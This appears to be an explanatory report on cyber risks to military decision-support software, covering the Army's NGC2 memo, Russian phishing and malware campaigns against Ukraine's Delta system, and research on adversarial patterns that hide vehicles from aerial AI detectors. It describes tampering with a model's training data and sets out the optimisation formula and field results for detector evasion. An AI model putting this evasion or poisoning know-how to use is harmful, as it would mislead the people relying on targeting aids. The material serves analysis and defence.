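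### What an intruder or insider could have done

Nobody has reported an attack on NGC2. The possibilities below are inferences from the three faults and from the way decision aids use data.

Open access would have helped a spy even if he changed nothing. An enemy who can see what the platform has detected also learns what it has missed. If he parks ten vehicles under different camouflage nets and only six appear on the American map, he knows which nets work. An outsider would struggle to see a model's answers, but anyone with an account on this platform could have seen them. A spy could also have looked up the recommendations commanders were receiving and prepared for them.

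It is unclear from the published extracts how far an ordinary user could change records as well as open them. Changing them would be worse, because a stolen login from a supply unit might then have been enough to delete the record of an enemy column or shift a friendly position by a few kilometres. An aid that recommends targets would then have based its recommendations on false data, even while working correctly.

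The lack of logs would have mattered most after someone discovered the deception. Staff could have corrected the one false position they knew about, but they could not have traced the account behind it or listed its other changes. They would also have struggled to tell sabotage from a typing error. Without logs, an insider also has little reason to fear getting caught.

An attacker could exploit a hidden flaw in an unassessed application to alter what it displays, misleading its users without changing the shared data. If the application contains an AI model, an attacker could also tamper with the supplier's training data, and a code scan would probably miss the tampering.

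Chiulli's list of dangers included "data spillage", the escape of classified data to places or people not cleared for it, which can happen without an enemy's involvement. A summarising aid with access to all the data might include a secret source in a report for someone without clearance because the source was relevant.

Insiders were perhaps a greater worry than outsiders because they would have needed only their own accounts, while an outsider would still have had to get into a tactical network first. There were also many potential insiders, since a division has thousands of soldiers and NGC2 is for every echelon. A person would still have approved the aid's recommendations.

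### What the companies and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns in it. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters on 3 October that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that many issues had taken days or weeks to fix.

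In their published replies, none of the three denied that the memo was accurate on the day Chiulli signed it. Anduril disputed that it was still accurate a month later. Palantir disputed, at most, that the trouble lay in its own product, and its statement could be true even if everything in the memo was too. The code flaws that Chiulli counted were in hosted applications, and open access can result from how someone sets up permissions, even when the underlying software has no errors. For the same reason, Palantir's statement does little to answer the memo, because a missing control lets people in just as well as a coding mistake does, even if it isn't a vulnerability in the narrow sense.

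The claims about repairs are harder to judge. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes a written statement in which Garciga credits streamlined processes with helping the programme office and the vendor to triage vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". That is a weaker claim than the article's title, because triage means sorting problems by urgency, and a mitigation can be as simple as disconnecting a faulty application until someone repairs it. Garciga's remark to Reuters about the one remaining application also concerned code flaws. Anduril's statement also covered the other concerns, but it did not explain how the company had limited what users could open or when logging began.

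Patching known flaws within weeks is quite believable, but deciding who may see what usually takes longer, because somebody has to label the data before software can enforce access rules. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army staff's head of networks, discussed this at a Washington conference soon after the leak. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes him on identity management ("We really want to achieve that") and on how to get access control based on attributes and labels. He was talking about Army data in general, so NGC2 may have been further along. It may also have received a cruder fix, such as a few broad user groups, which would have removed the worst of the problem.

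### Security measures in 2026

The Army has since said more about the unassessed applications than about the memo's other concerns. By the summer of 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command and control, told reporters that each one goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Rey said that security teams scan software during integration and keep scanning it after soldiers start to use it. The Army has also turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements.

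If the Army applies these checks as described, they answer Chiulli's third complaint. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, defended continuous scanning by saying that building the whole system first and taking it apart for checks afterwards "would take forever". He is probably right, particularly for software that changes every few weeks. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, but that is hard to reconcile with a prototype that was hosting unassessed applications in September 2025.

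During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. The episode is encouraging either way, because a year earlier Chiulli had written that the Army lacked visibility into the platform. But monitoring how an application behaves is different from recording what each person does, and such tools may miss a soldier who opens files he does not need or an intruder who enters one false position under a real officer's name.

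Automatic quarantine also carries risks in battle. A false alarm could remove the application that tracks enemy drones just when the crew needs it. An enemy who learned what triggers the quarantine could try to set it off. Commanders would presumably want a say in which applications the software may cut off without approval.

The Army has also simplified the login. An earlier version of the tablet software required soldiers to enter long, complex passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors for a redesign, and soldiers now log in once while other security controls run in the background. This may well improve security, because people who find a login frustrating tend to share passwords or leave devices unlocked. But an enemy who captures a tablet may find it already logged in. How much the enemy gains depends on what that soldier's account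 can open, which is affected by the first fault in the memo.

The Army has said the least about that fault. GAO notes that the requirements for the data layer include services that help manage security and access, but these requirements are only goals. The most concrete approval on record is for Palantir's cloud service, which NGC2 relies on. In February 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks, extended its authorisation of the service to equipment outside the company's cloud, including computers in the field, as Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* reports. The authorisation was not a new test of NGC2, and an approved cloud can still host a badly configured application.

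Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that Congress, in the final defence bill for fiscal 2026, held back 50 per cent of the platform's money until the Army supplied more information, which the Washington Times describes as funding plans and proof of encryption certified by the National Security Agency. This may not have been a response to the memo, because Garbarino (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, had already proposed a limit on the funds and questions about encryption in a draft dated 27 August, nine days before Chiulli signed the memo. Encryption stops an enemy from reading intercepted radio traffic, but the memo was about a different danger, from people for whom the system decrypts everything.

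### Testing and fielding

The Army tested NGC2 repeatedly in 2026, and the published results mostly concern whether it worked. GAO summarises the Army Test and Evaluation Command's evaluation of an exercise in January and February, about five months after the memo. The evaluators saw progress in AI applications and in sharing data with other services and allied forces. They postponed until later events a review of system vulnerabilities and a study of how the platform would survive new threats.

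Army Cyber Command told Axios that it had carried out cyber defence assessments alongside the tests for a year and passed its findings to the developers. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that in May the 4th Infantry Division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats. The announcement does not say whether any attackers got in, what they could reach or how long the defenders took to notice.

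The largest test came in July, when about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for ten days. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that troops found the live tracking and some AI-backed applications useful, but that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. These faults can also make deception harder to notice, because crews who are used to gaps in the display are less likely to suspect an enemy when a unit disappears from it. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. Drawing a map by hand from radio reports is slow, but an intruder in the data layer cannot edit it, so the Army might benefit from keeping a few even after everyone has learned the software.

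GAO's report, published on 20 August, recommended a detailed fielding schedule and an estimate of the total cost, and the department accepted both recommendations. The auditors had set out to examine whether the Army could meet users' needs and extend the platform across the service, so their report is good evidence on planning but does not establish that the platform is secure.

By then the Army had already decided to expand. In June it chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for all units, with Palantir and another software firm, Raft, as partners. Lockheed Martin moved into a supporting role, and an Anduril manager told DefenseScoop (2026) that the company hoped to finish installing its data layer at the 25th Infantry Division by the end of the year. The autumn brought further steps:

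- In September III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the transport and infrastructure layers, without the data and application layers, according to Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*.
- In early October Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first $162.8 million will extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific, as Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reports.
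- In mid-October the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for new applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.

The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the platform by the end of fiscal 2032. The pace depends on resources, the head of the formation responsible for fielding told Ceder (2026) in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*. In early November, McFarlane, Ellis and Evans (2026) discussed the platform on a podcast, *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot*, whose introduction calls the change a revolution. Lieutenant General McFarlane commands I Corps.

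Of these steps, the move to I Corps probably matters most for access control. I Corps is due to get all four layers, including data and applications, where the faults described in the memo occurred. III Armored Corps is getting only radios, satellite terminals and servers for now. More units mean more accounts for an enemy to steal. Working with allies also means deciding which records a Filipino or Australian officer may open, a question that barely arises inside one American division. Because the units will share a common data layer, any fix the Army has made to the permissions will reach all of them, as will any fault it has left in place.

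Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, has argued that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". He has a point, because an army that waits for perfect software keeps using its old, disconnected systems, and slow decisions also get soldiers killed. His argument supports fielding a system with known, tolerable faults. It is weaker when nobody can tell whether an intruder is present, because commanders then cannot weigh the risk. Permissions and logs are also easier to build into a data layer before dozens of applications depend on it.

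### What is not public

The full memo is unpublished, and outsiders know it only from press extracts. Those extracts omit the names of the four applications with code flaws and the evidence behind the "very high risk" rating. The Army has not announced whether Chiulli or anyone else has formally lowered that rating, or on what grounds. Army Cyber Command's findings are not public either.

No organization outside the Army has published a retest either. The memo shows that the Army's reviewers can be blunt, so their later assessments may be just as thorough, but the public learned of the first one only through a leak. The Army has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could say more without revealing much, because the three faults can be tested simply. A tester could log in with a low clearance and request a restricted record, change a practice record and check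 whether the log records who made the change, and submit an application with a harmless planted flaw to see whether the scanners detect it. An outside team such as the Pentagon's operational test office could run these checks at I Corps and publish only whether the platform passed.

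## Russian attempts to enter Ukraine's battlefield software

Nobody has reported an attack on NGC2, but attackers have repeatedly tried to get into comparable software that Ukraine has used throughout its war with Russia. Ukrainian and allied agencies have described several of these attempts. The attackers sought passwords, documents and soldiers' positions, and there is no evidence that they tampered with an AI model in any of the cases below.

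### Delta and its AI functions

Delta gives Ukraine's armed forces a shared picture of the battlefield. Its developers began work in 2016 and updated it heavily just before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, according to *Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023) by the US security company Recorded Future. The armed forces officially adopted it on 4 February 2023, after using it in combat for a year. Delta combines data from drones, satellites, cameras and electronic-warfare systems, and it reportedly helped sink the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists live drone video and a secure chat among Delta's services. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced a decree introducing Delta at all levels of the armed forces.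 Janes reports that Delta runs on laptops, tablets and phones, and that troops also use a separate program, Kropyva.

Accounts of Delta from 2022 and early 2023 describe a shared map and faster decisions, so the AI functions probably came later. They work mainly on video. Inside Delta's streaming module, the Avengers platform searches footage from drones and fixed cameras and finds 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. In August 2025 Shmyhal said an AI component helped identify and target Russian equipment in real time. That October he put recognition accuracy at up to 70 per cent and the average detection time at 2.2 seconds, according to RBC-Ukraine.

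The 2022 attackers were therefore probably seeking access to a shared map and its users' accounts. Those accounts may now also give access to the output of a detector.

### A fake site, a boast and a fake certificate

One of Delta's developers told The Record that Russian attackers set up a copy of the system's website in August 2022 and that one user logged in to it. The attackers obtained that user's data. A password does not protect against this trick, because the user enters it on the attackers' site. It is not publicly known whether the attackers then got into the real Delta.

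On 1 November a pro-Russian group called Joker DPR said it had broken into Delta and could watch the Ukrainian army use it in real time. The group published images, documents and a video as proof. Ukraine's defence ministry replied the same day that it had detected no breaches and that the claim was psychological warfare (Petrenko, 2022, *Defence Ministry reports new Russian psyop against Ukraine's Armed Forces*). Two days later the group repeated its claim on the Instagram page of Ukraine's commander-in-chief, which it had taken over.

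Recorded Future concluded that the group had probably gained some access, but much less than it claimed. Most of the published material could have come from individual users' accounts, which the group could have reached through an insider or a stolen login. The Record also reports that the hackers' access was limited. The ministry's denial may still have been sincere, because a login by the wrong person with a correct password can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. The August phishing could have supplied the login, although nobody has publicly connected the two.

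Recorded Future's other arguments are weaker. It reasons that after a serious breach the army would have switched to a system such as Kropyva instead of formally adopting Delta three months later. But an army at war may keep using a compromised system because it has nothing better. The company also argues that a group with deep access would have kept quiet about it. This is more persuasive, though a group that had just lost its access might well boast about having had it.

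Even if the boast was mostly false, it could make commanders doubt Delta and hesitate to use it or share information through it. Recorded Future thinks this could affect the outcome of the war. Smith and Ingram made a similar point about flooding an aid with false alarms until its users stop trusting it, but a few screenshots might be enough to undermine trust in Delta.

The best-documented attempt on Delta came in December 2022. On 17 December, the defence ministry's innovation centre alerted CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, to messages telling Delta users to update their certificates, the digital files that help to prove identity and encrypt traffic. Security Affairs reports that the attackers sent the messages through messaging apps and from a ministry employee's email account, which they had taken over. An attached PDF imitated a police intelligence digest and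 linked to an archive on a fake Delta domain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ukraine's Delta Military Intel System Hit by Attacks* describes how the program in the archive pretended to install a certificate while it launched two pieces of malware. FateGrab took emails, databases, scripts and documents, and StealDeal took data from web browsers, where many people save their passwords.

The protection of the employee's mailbox clearly failed, which undermined the recipients' usual defence of checking who sent a message. Allowing only approved programs to run, one of the mitigations Cruz and colleagues listed, might have stopped the fake installer.

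Nobody has reported a failure in Delta itself. The Record first described the software as breached but later corrected its story. A ministry spokesperson told The Record that her team had stopped the incident "in the preparation stage". She also said that the team responds immediately when attackers compromise a user, which suggests that a few users may have run the program, though the ministry gave no number. CERT-UA attributed the attack only to a cluster of activity that it calls UAC-0142, but SecurityWeek considers Russia the likely culprit.

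### Captured tablets and Infamous Chisel

In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had blocked an attempt to enter the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. It did not name the system. Russian troops had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield, and hackers planned to use the tablets' existing access to enter the system and spread malware. The SBU found nearly ten malware samples and blamed Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

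An attacker with a captured tablet can bypass many access controls because the device is already authorized on the network, the software is installed, and the soldier may still be logged in. The remaining defenses are the screen lock and how quickly the unit reports the loss and an administrator revokes the tablet's access. The SBU did not say which of these measures, if any, stopped the attackers, or how long they had the tablets before anyone noticed. It also did not disclose when the attempts took place, according to the Kyiv Independent.

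On 31 August, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of malware that Sandworm had used against Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices. *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), the version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the malware replaces a standard Android program that handles network connections. The malware runs the original program in the background, so the device behaves normally, and it starts with full privileges every time the device is switched on.

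About once a day, the malware then copies documents, pictures and databases, along with everything in the folders of certain apps, including browsers, messengers, a password-code generator and several programs made for the Ukrainian military. It checks for new configuration files every ten minutes and scans the local network for other devices every two days. A hidden connection also lets the attackers log in to the tablet remotely.

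The stolen files probably leave through the tablet's own virtual private network, the encrypted tunnel meant to protect its traffic, so they look like ordinary military data. Otherwise the malware has little to conceal it. CISA rates its sophistication as low to medium and suggests that the attackers saw no need for stealth, because many Android devices have no software that would detect it. This case, in which the attacker was a state at war, supports the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers use the easiest method that works.

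CISA's analysis describes what the malware can do, but not how many tablets it infected, what it took from them or, as SecurityWeek points out, how it got onto them. Installing it requires a level of control that ordinary apps do not have. That control is usually easier to get with the device in hand, which fits the SBU's account that the malware came in on captured tablets but does not prove it. Even if the SBU kept the attackers out of the system behind the tablets, as it claims, Sandworm may still have stolen data from individual tablets.

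### Fake apps from 2023 to 2026

Most of the later attempts have used fake or altered copies of software that soldiers know. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian hackers target Ukrainian military mobile devices via Telegram and Signal* (2024) covers a case from 2023. *Russian Cyber Operations*, a report on the second half of 2024 by Ukraine's state cyber agency, SSSCIP, describes three more. Cybersecurity Help's *CERT-UA warns of phishing campaign using GitHub and malware* and ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications to Target Users* (2026) relay CERT-UA warnings.

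| Date | Bait | What the attackers sought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | An installer for Kropyva | Spying on the device | Ukrainska Pravda |
| September 2024 | A phone version of GRISELDA, a military AI system | Contacts, keystrokes and login sessions | SSSCIP |
| September 2024 | An altered copy of Ochi, a surveillance system | Username, password and location | SSSCIP |
| Late 2024 | A Windows version of Army+, an app for military paperwork | Hidden remote access to the computer | SSSCIP |
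| From January 2026 | "Updates" to civilian and military apps | Running a program on the victim's computer | Cybersecurity Help |
| July 2026 | An antivirus app from an account called "Delta_security" | Contacts, documents and live location | ThaiCERT |

This case is the closest to an attack on a military AI system, because GRISELDA uses AI to enter, process and pass on information. But GRISELDA has no phone version. The attackers used its name and copied its website, and SSSCIP does not report that they reached the real system.

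The altered Ochi app was probably harder to spot because it kept the original's functions. SSSCIP thinks the attackers added their own code to the genuine program. If the phone had checked the app's digital signature against the real developer's, the check would have exposed the change, but the link led to a file on Google Drive rather than to an official app store.

The account in the July 2026 case threatened users with suspension and then sent them the fake antivirus app. Its name probably alludes to the battlefield system, though ThaiCERT does not confirm this. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT-UA traced the campaign to part of Sandworm. Nearly four years after the fake certificates, attackers were still posing as the people who protect soldiers' accounts, presumably because the tactic still works on some soldiers.

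SSSCIP also provides the clearest official statement that attackers steal logins to battlefield systems. It describes a group, active since at least 2022, that specialises in stealing credentials for Delta, Kropyva and another military system, TENETA, as well as for messaging apps. It does not say how many logins the group stole or whether any worked. SSSCIP later reported that attackers sometimes return to a compromised system, possibly to check whether stolen credentials are still valid. Changing a password after an incident is therefore worthwhile even if the incident seems to have had no consequences.

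The overall numbers are hard to interpret. Military-sector incidents registered by SSSCIP rose 82 per cent, from 276 in the first half of 2024 to 502 in the second, while critical and high-severity incidents across all sectors fell from 48 to 11. These figures leave out cases that other cyber centres registered, and some of the rise in malware infections came from better detection. The head of the SBU has spoken of more than 1,700 "technical intrusions" into the defence forces' networks since the invasion, but Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s counterintelligence exposes 1,700 attempts at cyberattacks targeting defense forces* describes the same number as attempts, which may be as minor as an unopened email.

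Both sides also have reasons to distort their accounts, since Ukrainian agencies want soldiers to trust the software and groups like Joker DPR want them to distrust it. SSSCIP says it withholds many details so that attackers cannot adapt.

### What a stolen login or tablet would give an attacker

An attacker with a working account can see at least part of the battlefield picture. This has probably happened, since Joker DPR's material seems to have come from such accounts. On the NGC2 prototype that Chiulli assessed, any account would have given access to everything. Delta's ordinary accounts appear to give less, since Recorded Future distinguishes between what they could open and the system as a whole, but the ministry has not published its access rules. Files that Infamous Chisel collects once a day would often be too old for aiming at a moving column, though still useful for working out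 which units are where. For a live view, the attacker would need the stolen login or the remote connection.

An attacker who controlled a reconnaissance unit's tablet could presumably also add false sightings to the map under that unit's name. Nobody has reported this in Ukraine. The Infamous Chisel components that CISA describes collect data and give attackers access, but none forges reports.

If Shmyhal's 70 per cent means that seven in ten of Delta's detections are correct, about 3,600 of the 12,000 weekly detections are wrong, and one forged vehicle would hardly stand out among them. But crews who see that many mistakes probably check the video before they fire. A sighting typed in under a trusted unit's name may get less scrutiny than a box drawn by software, so a forger would probably do better to fake a soldier's report than an AI detection.

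An attacker with access to the streaming module could also learn which camouflage defeats the detector, as an attacker could on NGC2. No public evidence suggests that Russia has had an account with access to the video.

Tampering with stored images could have effects outside Ukraine. On 24 August 2026, Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement that opens the Avengers Labs database of millions of captured objects for training AI models. Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification, according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). If an intruder changed labels in the database, British models could learn the errors too. There is no sign that anyone has done so.

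### The artillery app and the missing howitzers

Establishing whether an intrusion changed anything on the battlefield is harder still. The best-known attempt concerns an Android app that a Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Sherstuk, wrote to help crews of the D-30 towed howitzer process targeting data faster. In December 2016 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that a Russian group, Fancy Bear, had hidden malware in a copy of the app and spread it on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. The malware could reveal how a unit was organised and roughly where it was.

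CrowdStrike also said that the D-30 had suffered the highest losses of any weapon between 2013 and 2016, and that the infected app "may have contributed" to them, as SecurityWeek quotes it. CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016) originally put those losses at more than 80 per cent. The company amended the figure in March 2017, after an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, estimated that Ukraine had lost 15 to 20 per cent of its pre-war D-30s in combat, not counting a battalion in Crimea that Russia had captured whole. Ukrainian army officials denied the reported losses and any link between the app and the guns they had lost, according to Novotný's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*.

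The correction removes most of the reason to think the malware destroyed guns, because that argument started from an unusually high loss rate that needed an explanation. It does not affect the finding that the malware existed.

Even an accurate loss rate could not have shown whether the malware caused howitzer losses. Howitzers draw fire because they are near the front and because drones and radar find them. An approximate position from a phone would at most have told a Russian drone crew where to look. To isolate the malware's effect, an investigator would need to know which crews had the infected copy and compare their losses with those of similar crews without it on the same stretch of front. The Ukrainian army might be able to identify some of the crews that had it, but only Russian records would show whether anyone used the stolen positions to choose a target. Nobody has published even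 a disputed estimate of losses for Delta and the captured tablets.

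## Deceiving AI that searches aerial images

The attackers in Ukraine targeted accounts and devices. Evasion, such as putting a printed pattern on a truck's roof, requires access to neither because it changes only what the camera records. Researchers have made detectors miss objects this way many times in computer tests. They have had much less success with real objects and cameras, and the few outdoor tests have produced conflicting results.

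### How a detector fills a target list

Overhead images are large, so software often cuts them into tiles. A detector such as YOLOv3, an older model that many aerial studies still use, divides each tile into three grids of cells, from coarse to fine. For every cell it proposes three boxes and gives each a label and a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain an object. Most scores are close to zero. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold, which was 0.5 in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Where several boxes cover the same vehicle, the software keeps the one with the highest score.

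The result is a short list of detections, with entries such as "truck, 0.91, this position". In a system like the Maven Smart System, these detections can become candidates on a target list, which analysts check and commanders rank. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for a NATO air-power centre, armed forces had already used image models to find people and objects in Iraq and Syria. A truck that scores 0.49 falls below the threshold and is left off the list of detections, so nobody who uses the list has a reason to ask about it. A lower threshold would recover the truck but also add many false alarms.

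Nobody has published a test of deceptive patterns on Maven's detectors. The evidence comes from research models, most of which detect cars. Military models with more and better training data may behave differently.

### The formula for a pattern that survives the camera

The one-step formula near the start of this reference alters the pixels of a single existing image. A pattern on a roof has to work in photographs that nobody has taken yet, from heights and angles the attacker cannot choose. The standard method, called Expectation over Transformation, looks for the pattern that does best on average:

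δ* = arg max E[ L( f( t(x, δ) ), y ) ], over all δ in Δ

- δ is the pattern, and Δ is the set of patterns the attacker could actually make, in colours a printer can reproduce and small enough for the roof.
- x is a photograph of the vehicle from above, and t is a random change of distance, angle and light. Together, t(x, δ) is the photograph with the pattern in place, as a camera would record it under those conditions.
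- f is the detector, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the detector's output is.
- E is the average over all the photographs and changes, and δ* is the pattern that makes this average error largest.

Du and colleagues used a more direct goal than L. They searched for the pattern that minimizes the detector's highest score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reporting threshold is 0.5 and a drone sees the same truck three times:

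| View | Score without pattern | Score with pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead, low, in sun | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Overhead, high, in sun | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| At a slant, in shade | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The average score drops from 0.87 to 0.46, which is below the threshold, but the detector still reports the truck in the slanting view. A circling drone gets many views. If a pattern hid the truck in 90 per cent of them, and the views were independent, the chance of the truck staying hidden in ten views would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent. Successive video frames look alike, so the views are not independent and the real chance would be higher.

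A pattern is also less effective when it has to work on every vehicle and from every view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this effect using computer-generated aerial images and a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Patterns computed separately for each of 24 images defeated the model every time. A single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded on 58 per cent of those images, and on 42 per cent once it was limited to what a printer could produce. A crew that has to print its pattern is limited to the 42 per cent rate. An intruder who can edit images before the detector processes them could use a new pattern for each one.

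### Tests on a computer

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted adversarial patterns onto car roofs in aerial photographs of a street. The detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell from 56 to 6 per cent. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20 per cent, so 36 of the 50 points lost did not depend on the adversarial design.

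Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their other measure supports this better, since the optimised pattern lowered the detector's scores by 73 per cent on average and the random one by 29 per cent. But a crew that only wants the detector to miss its truck may not need an optimised pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues made a similar comparison on four detectors, with stricter limits on colour and size. Their optimised patterns hid 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles, and an ordinary decal of the same size hid 1 to 5 per cent. The optimisation never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Without an ordinary decal as a control, a study can easily credit the algorithm with an effect that a plain covering would also have had.

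*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that repaints the whole vehicle instead. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained an image generator to blend a vehicle into its surroundings while lowering a detector's confidence. A standard precision measure fell by more than 38 per cent on photographs taken from the ground and from above.

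This camouflage is also meant to look natural to people, unlike a bright printed square. Matching the immediate surroundings suits a parked vehicle, but a moving one would need new paint at every stop, so the team also tried colours taken from something common in the wider scene. All of this was done in photographs. Painting a real vehicle to match is a further step, and the team's physical test was small and used scale models.

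### Printed patterns under a real camera

Du and colleagues ran the most successful outdoor test. They fixed printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to the roofs of three cars, or laid strips around the cars, and filmed them from a tenth floor and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's scores fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of their usual level. The score for one car with strips around it fell from 0.914 to 0.288, well below the detection threshold.

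The conditions favoured the attacker because the team knew everything about the detector and had photographed the same street and car park beforehand to design the patterns. The team printed only optimised patterns, so the effect of an ordinary sheet outdoors is unknown. In computer tests of the car park scene, random patterns lowered scores by 51 per cent and the best optimised patterns by 88 per cent. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures are the same 2021 measurements, not results from a second field test.

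A year later, a RAND team got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The team drove a Jeep with a 1.2-metre square patterned sheet on its roof around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres. They also laid patterns on the ground along its route. In computer tests, their larger pattern had cut one detector's precision from 0.71 to 0.02. In the desert, they found no frame in which a pattern worked, and they concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated.

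However, the test put the attacker at a disadvantage. The team made most of the patterns without the random changes in the formula above. One pattern, made for satellite images, would have had to cover a square 48 metres wide, about forty times the width of the print. On a computer, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to cancel its effect. The failure is therefore probably stronger evidence against patterns made without the averaging step than against carefully made ones, although the team reports that training with changes of size did not help.

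Distance would explain much of the disagreement. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues measured how often their printable pattern defeated the pixel-labelling model from almost directly overhead:

| Height of the camera | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

A camera blurs fine detail. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, each pixel spans about seven cells of a 2-metre decal with 256 cells along each side (256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.2), so the camera blends some 50 cells into one colour. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, the whole decal is less than seven pixels wide and hardly any of the pattern could survive. A longer lens restores the detail, so a decal may work better against a high-flying drone with good optics than against a low-flying one with a cheap camera.

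Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. With no successes in 21 attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with the data, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3 per cent

The test cannot rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate predicted by the simulation, because 21 failures in a row would happen about one time in fifteen at that rate. The only success came in a closer shot, which the team had excluded because it fell outside the simulated range. That success is at least consistent with the effect of distance.

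### Unknown models and bad weather

In most of these tests the attacker knew the model. A real enemy often has to design a pattern on a substitute model, without knowing whether it will work on the target. Shrestha and colleagues designed their patterns on one pixel-labelling model and one detector, then tried them on others. The patterns beat a plain decal by 49 to 60 percentage points on one new pixel-labelling model, but by less than two on another.

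Other results are just as mixed. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches made for a different task lowered one detector's precision only from 36.9 to 33.6 on everyday photographs. Adding image noise lowered it to 20.9, though the noise alone would presumably have caused part of that drop. Fang and colleagues found that their camouflage still worked against new detectors. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier claimed the same for patterns placed around a target instead of on it.

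So attacks do transfer, but an attacker cannot count on it. He also has trouble finding out whether an attack worked, unless he has a stolen login that shows him the defender's detections.

Weather weakens both the detector and the pattern meant to deceive it. In Woo and Lee's test, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light cut the detector's precision from 56 to 34 per cent even with no pattern present. The same conditions reduced the roof pattern's average effect on scores from 73 to 64 per cent. Viewing angle probably matters more than light. The success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' pattern fell from 29 per cent near the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, but ranged only from 11 to 17 per cent between evening and morning light.

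### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known wartime example used car tyres rather than a computed pattern. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres could confuse cruise missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored picture, by breaking up the aircraft's infrared outline. The article said it was unknown whether the tactic works.

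Some observers thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from drones. Russia has not explained them, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. A Russian Telegram channel that published a photograph of a tyre-covered Su-34 also gave no reason, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*.

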